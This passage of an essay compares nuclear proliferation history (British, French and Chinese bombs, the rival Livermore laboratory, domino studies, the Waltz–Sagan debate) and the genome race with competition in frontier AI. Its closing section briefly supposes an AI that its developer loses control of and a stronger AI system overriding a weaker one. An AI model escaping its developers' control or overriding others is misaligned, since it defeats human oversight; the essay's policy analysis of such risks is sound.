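Negotiations in the late 1940s give a better idea of what sharing could have changed. Arneson's letters of December 1949 describe an American suggestion that leading British scientists join the American program, which would have curtailed Britain's own weapons work. TIME's *Atomic Age Bombs for Britain* reported a British proposal to let the United States make the bombs for at least three years in return for full information and some bombs stored on British soil. But according to The Independent, Britain refused when General Eisenhower offered it the bomb in 1949 to get it to abandon its own research. Britain seems to have been willing to pause production in exchange for a secure share, but not to give up the ability to make bombs. Fuchs, who had gone on to lead theoretical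 physics in the British program, confessed soon afterward. His spying, which was supposed to balance American power, thus helped end the prospect of a joint program with America's closest ally.

The British bomb was a weak check on the United States. In 1948, before it had a bomb, Britain gave up its right of consent over American use of atomic weapons, in a deal that brought it some technical information and the Americans more uranium. Two years later Attlee flew to Washington, worried that Truman might use atomic weapons in Korea. Truman said he had not authorized their use, but would not put a promise to consult Britain in writing. In 1956, four years after its first atomic test, Britain still had to abandon its invasion of Egypt when the United States opposed it. The British Academy observes that supporters of the British bomb often cited influence over the Americans but rarely explained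 how that influence worked.

Britain regained access to American technology. In October 1957, the month the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, Eisenhower agreed to seek an amendment to the McMahon Act, and Congress lifted the ban on cooperation the following June. British progress toward a hydrogen bomb helped, and so did Sputnik, which made the Americans feel vulnerable. Britain had built a bomb to avoid depending on the United States, but by 1963 it was buying American missiles to deliver it from submarines.

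France concluded from the Suez crisis that it could not count on American protection, and the United States did not give it the help it gave Britain. France tested a bomb in February 1960. China decided to build one in 1955, after American nuclear threats. The Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb in 1957 but withdrew the offer in June 1959. China tested its own bomb in October 1964, under the code name 596, for the year and month of the Soviet refusal. An ally's refusal to help did not stop the program in Britain, France or China.

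### A second laboratory under the same government

After the Soviet test, the physicist Edward Teller wanted an immediate effort to build a hydrogen bomb. He feared that Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, was too slow, and he became convinced that it was not committed to the bomb. He and the Nobel laureate Ernest Lawrence persuaded Congress to create a competing laboratory, Washington Monthly reports. It opened in Livermore, California, in 1952.

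Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb that same year, too soon for the new laboratory at Livermore to deserve the credit, but the press credited Livermore anyway. This annoyed the Los Alamos scientists, who were gleeful when Livermore's first two weapons tests failed in 1953. *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Bartman 2023) repeats a Livermore scientist's joke from the 1980s: "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy."

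The competition did produce new designs. In 1956 Teller shocked a naval conference by promising a one-megaton warhead small enough for a submarine's missile within five years. It would have to be less than a tenth the size of any existing weapon that powerful. The Navy deployed Livermore's small warhead in 1960. *Warhead politics*, a thesis on the two laboratories, notes that the labs took different approaches to weapons despite having nearly the same mission.

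The two weapons laboratories also check each other's work. Since the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, each has reviewed the other's designs every year, and they keep their simulation programs separate so that they can compare results. Supporters of a single AI project could copy this by giving two teams the same task, which would restore some of the comparison that evaluators lose when developers merge.

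Livermore did not add another nuclear power, because the American government owned both laboratories and controlled the weapons. That prevented a conflict between two arsenals, but it also meant Livermore could not protect anyone from that government. For the Soviet Union, the second laboratory just meant a stronger opponent.

### How often one bomb led to another

In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless efforts to prevent it succeeded. By 1975 there were seven, counting Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons, and India, which had carried out one test. There are nine today, not counting South Africa, which built six bombs but dismantled them.

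| Country | First test | Main fears behind the program |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | A German bomb |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | The American bomb |
| Britain | 1952 | The Soviet Union, and dependence on the United States |
| France | 1960 | The Soviet Union, and doubts about American protection |
| China | 1964 | American nuclear threats |
| India | 1974 | China's bomb |
| Pakistan | 1998 | India's bomb and larger army |
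| North Korea | 2006 | The United States and South Korea |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Invasion by its Arab neighbors |

All of them except Israel were at least partly responding to a bomb that another country had or might soon have. But most countries that feared another country's bomb did not build their own, so looking only at those that did exaggerates how often one bomb leads to another. China's test worried India, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Australia, but only India went on to test. No neighbor has yet built a bomb in response to North Korea's.

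Political scientists have used statistics to compare countries year by year and see what leads them to seek nuclear weapons. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, found that countries were more likely to seek them if they faced greater threats, had more developed economies or lacked a great power's protection. Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, also found that security concerns made countries more likely to start a program and to finish it. But conventional armies can be threatening too, so these findings do not show that a rival's bomb by itself leads a country to seek its own. Philipp Bleek's 2010 dissertation, whose title includes the phrase "nuclear dominoes rarely fall," examined whether it does.

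Miller (2014), in *Nuclear Dominoes*, argues that few countries acquired nuclear weapons partly because American officials expected the weapons to spread. China's nuclear test pushed several countries toward the bomb, and this alarmed Washington, which worked much harder to stop them. If he is right, the low number of nuclear states shows that governments can interrupt a chain of reactions, but not that such chains are harmless if left alone.

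All these studies depend on about ten successful nuclear weapons programs. According to *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009), researchers disagree even about when particular programs began, and the dates they choose can change the results.

Alliances reduced countries' need for their own nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary. South Korea, another ally, began a secret weapons program in the early 1970s after the United States withdrew some of its troops. American officials then threatened to end their support, and South Korea dropped the plan and ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2014) found that countries with such a guarantee were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire the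 bomb. Guarantees did not always prevent this, and France built its own bomb despite being a U.S. ally.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb. Stafford and Trager compare this exchange to their sharing model. The treaty also brought inspections, which reassured countries that would build a bomb only if a neighbor did. They could watch for signs of a neighbor's weapons program instead of guessing.

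Countries with no interest in the bomb had little reason to refuse to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the members' good record does not prove that the treaty changed their behavior. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this and still found that membership made countries less likely to pursue the bomb. But determined governments could avoid the treaty's limits by never joining, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, or by joining, cheating and leaving, as North Korea did.

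### Whether more holders mean more safety

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought people worried too much about the spread of nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that a country would not attack if even a few of its enemy's bombs might survive to hit its cities. Fear of losing several cities would be enough to stop its leaders, even if they were neither wise nor kind. A country with a small arsenal can therefore deter one with a large arsenal, and countries gain little by building more weapons. Waltz preferred a slow spread of nuclear weapons to either a fast spread or none.

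Scott Sagan answered that organizations, not perfectly rational leaders, look after the weapons. In their debate, published as a book in 1995, he argued that deterrence needs three conditions that military organizations often fail to meet. An established nuclear power must not attack while the newcomer has only a few bombs, the newcomer must hide or protect its weapons so that some would survive an attack, and both sides must avoid any accident or false alarm that would start a war.

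His research on American forces had found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which was probably a bear. Alarms went off at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm sent pilots running to aircraft armed with nuclear weapons because they believed war had started. An officer stopped them on the runway.

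A later conflict between India and Pakistan gave both Waltz and Sagan evidence for their views. In 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil, and the fighting killed about a thousand people. Waltz could point out that neither side let it grow into a full war, while Sagan could reply that some Pakistani officers had felt safe to attack because they had nuclear weapons.

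Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which fits Waltz's theory but is weak evidence that the risk is very small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent in every year since the first Soviet test, there would still have been a 46 percent chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 3 percent a year, the chance would have been about 10 percent. The record makes a high yearly risk unlikely, but we can't tell from it whether the system is safe or has been moderately lucky.

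### The race for the human genome

Competition can speed up a project without endangering anyone. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort to read all of human DNA, began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005 at a cost of about $3 billion. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years for about a tenth of the money.

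Scientists on the public project feared that one company would control the human genome, because Celera planned to sell access to its database and to patent some genes. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity funding a large share of the work, substantially increased its support within days. By that autumn the project had moved its finishing date up to 2003, and it soon decided to produce a rough draft first, by 2000. Both teams announced their drafts together at the White House on June 26, 2000. The public project finished in April 2003, two years ahead of its original schedule.

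In the race to sequence the human genome, the fear of sole control led to a good result. The public project published its data within 24 hours, which let Celera use the data but also kept anyone from owning the whole genome. Celera still held some genes privately until the public project sequenced them too. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2013) found that even this temporary control reduced later research and product development on those genes by about 20 to 30 percent.

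The rush also lowered quality. The drafts of 2000 had many thousands of gaps, which researchers spent the next three years closing. But these gaps were fixable, and Celera's mistakes could not destroy the public project. A scientist could therefore welcome the race for the genome and oppose a race for the atomic bomb without contradiction.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI developers could easily repeat the wartime mistake about Germany, because they also have to guess what their rivals are doing in secret. OpenAI reportedly guessed wrong before it released ChatGPT. The Allies had to capture a city to learn the truth, but AI companies could agree to let evaluators in. A company founded to counter a dangerous rival could also say in advance what evidence about that rival would persuade it to slow down. The Manhattan Project had no such condition, and it continued unaffected after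 one resignation.

American limits on selling advanced chips to China resemble the McMahon Act. The experience of Britain, France and China suggests that a capable country will carry on without the leader's help. But restrictions on chips may delay a rival for longer than restrictions on knowledge did, because British scientists went home from Los Alamos knowing much of what they needed, while a country cut off from chips needs factories as well as knowledge to make its own.

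Waltz's argument is harder to apply to AI. A country with a few protected bombs can deter one with thousands, because the larger arsenal doesn't protect its owner's cities from retaliation. AI has no known equivalent, and a developer with a slightly weaker system may be unable to stop a stronger one from overriding it. Founders who want a balance of power would therefore need to keep their company close to the leader, which would maintain the pressure to race. Deterrence also works only on someone who chooses to attack, so it wouldn't prevent an accident with an AI that its developer has lost control of.

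Sagan's worry about accidents applies better to AI, and is stronger there, because governments keep nearly all their nuclear weapons unused, while AI companies run their systems constantly and use them to build the next ones. The closest nuclear parallel to losing control of AI is the fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The first test ruled this out for the early atomic bombs. An AI developer faces a similar uncertainty each time it trains a much more capable model, because a safe result with the last model doesn't show that the next one will be safe.

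The small number of nuclear powers is also a poor guide to how many companies will build frontier AI. Atomic bombs earn no income, and Attlee had to exclude his economic ministers from the meeting to get Britain's bomb approved. AI attracts customers and investors. A government could persuade a threatened ally to stop pursuing a bomb by promising to protect it, but such a promise would not replace the income a company gives up by leaving the AI race.
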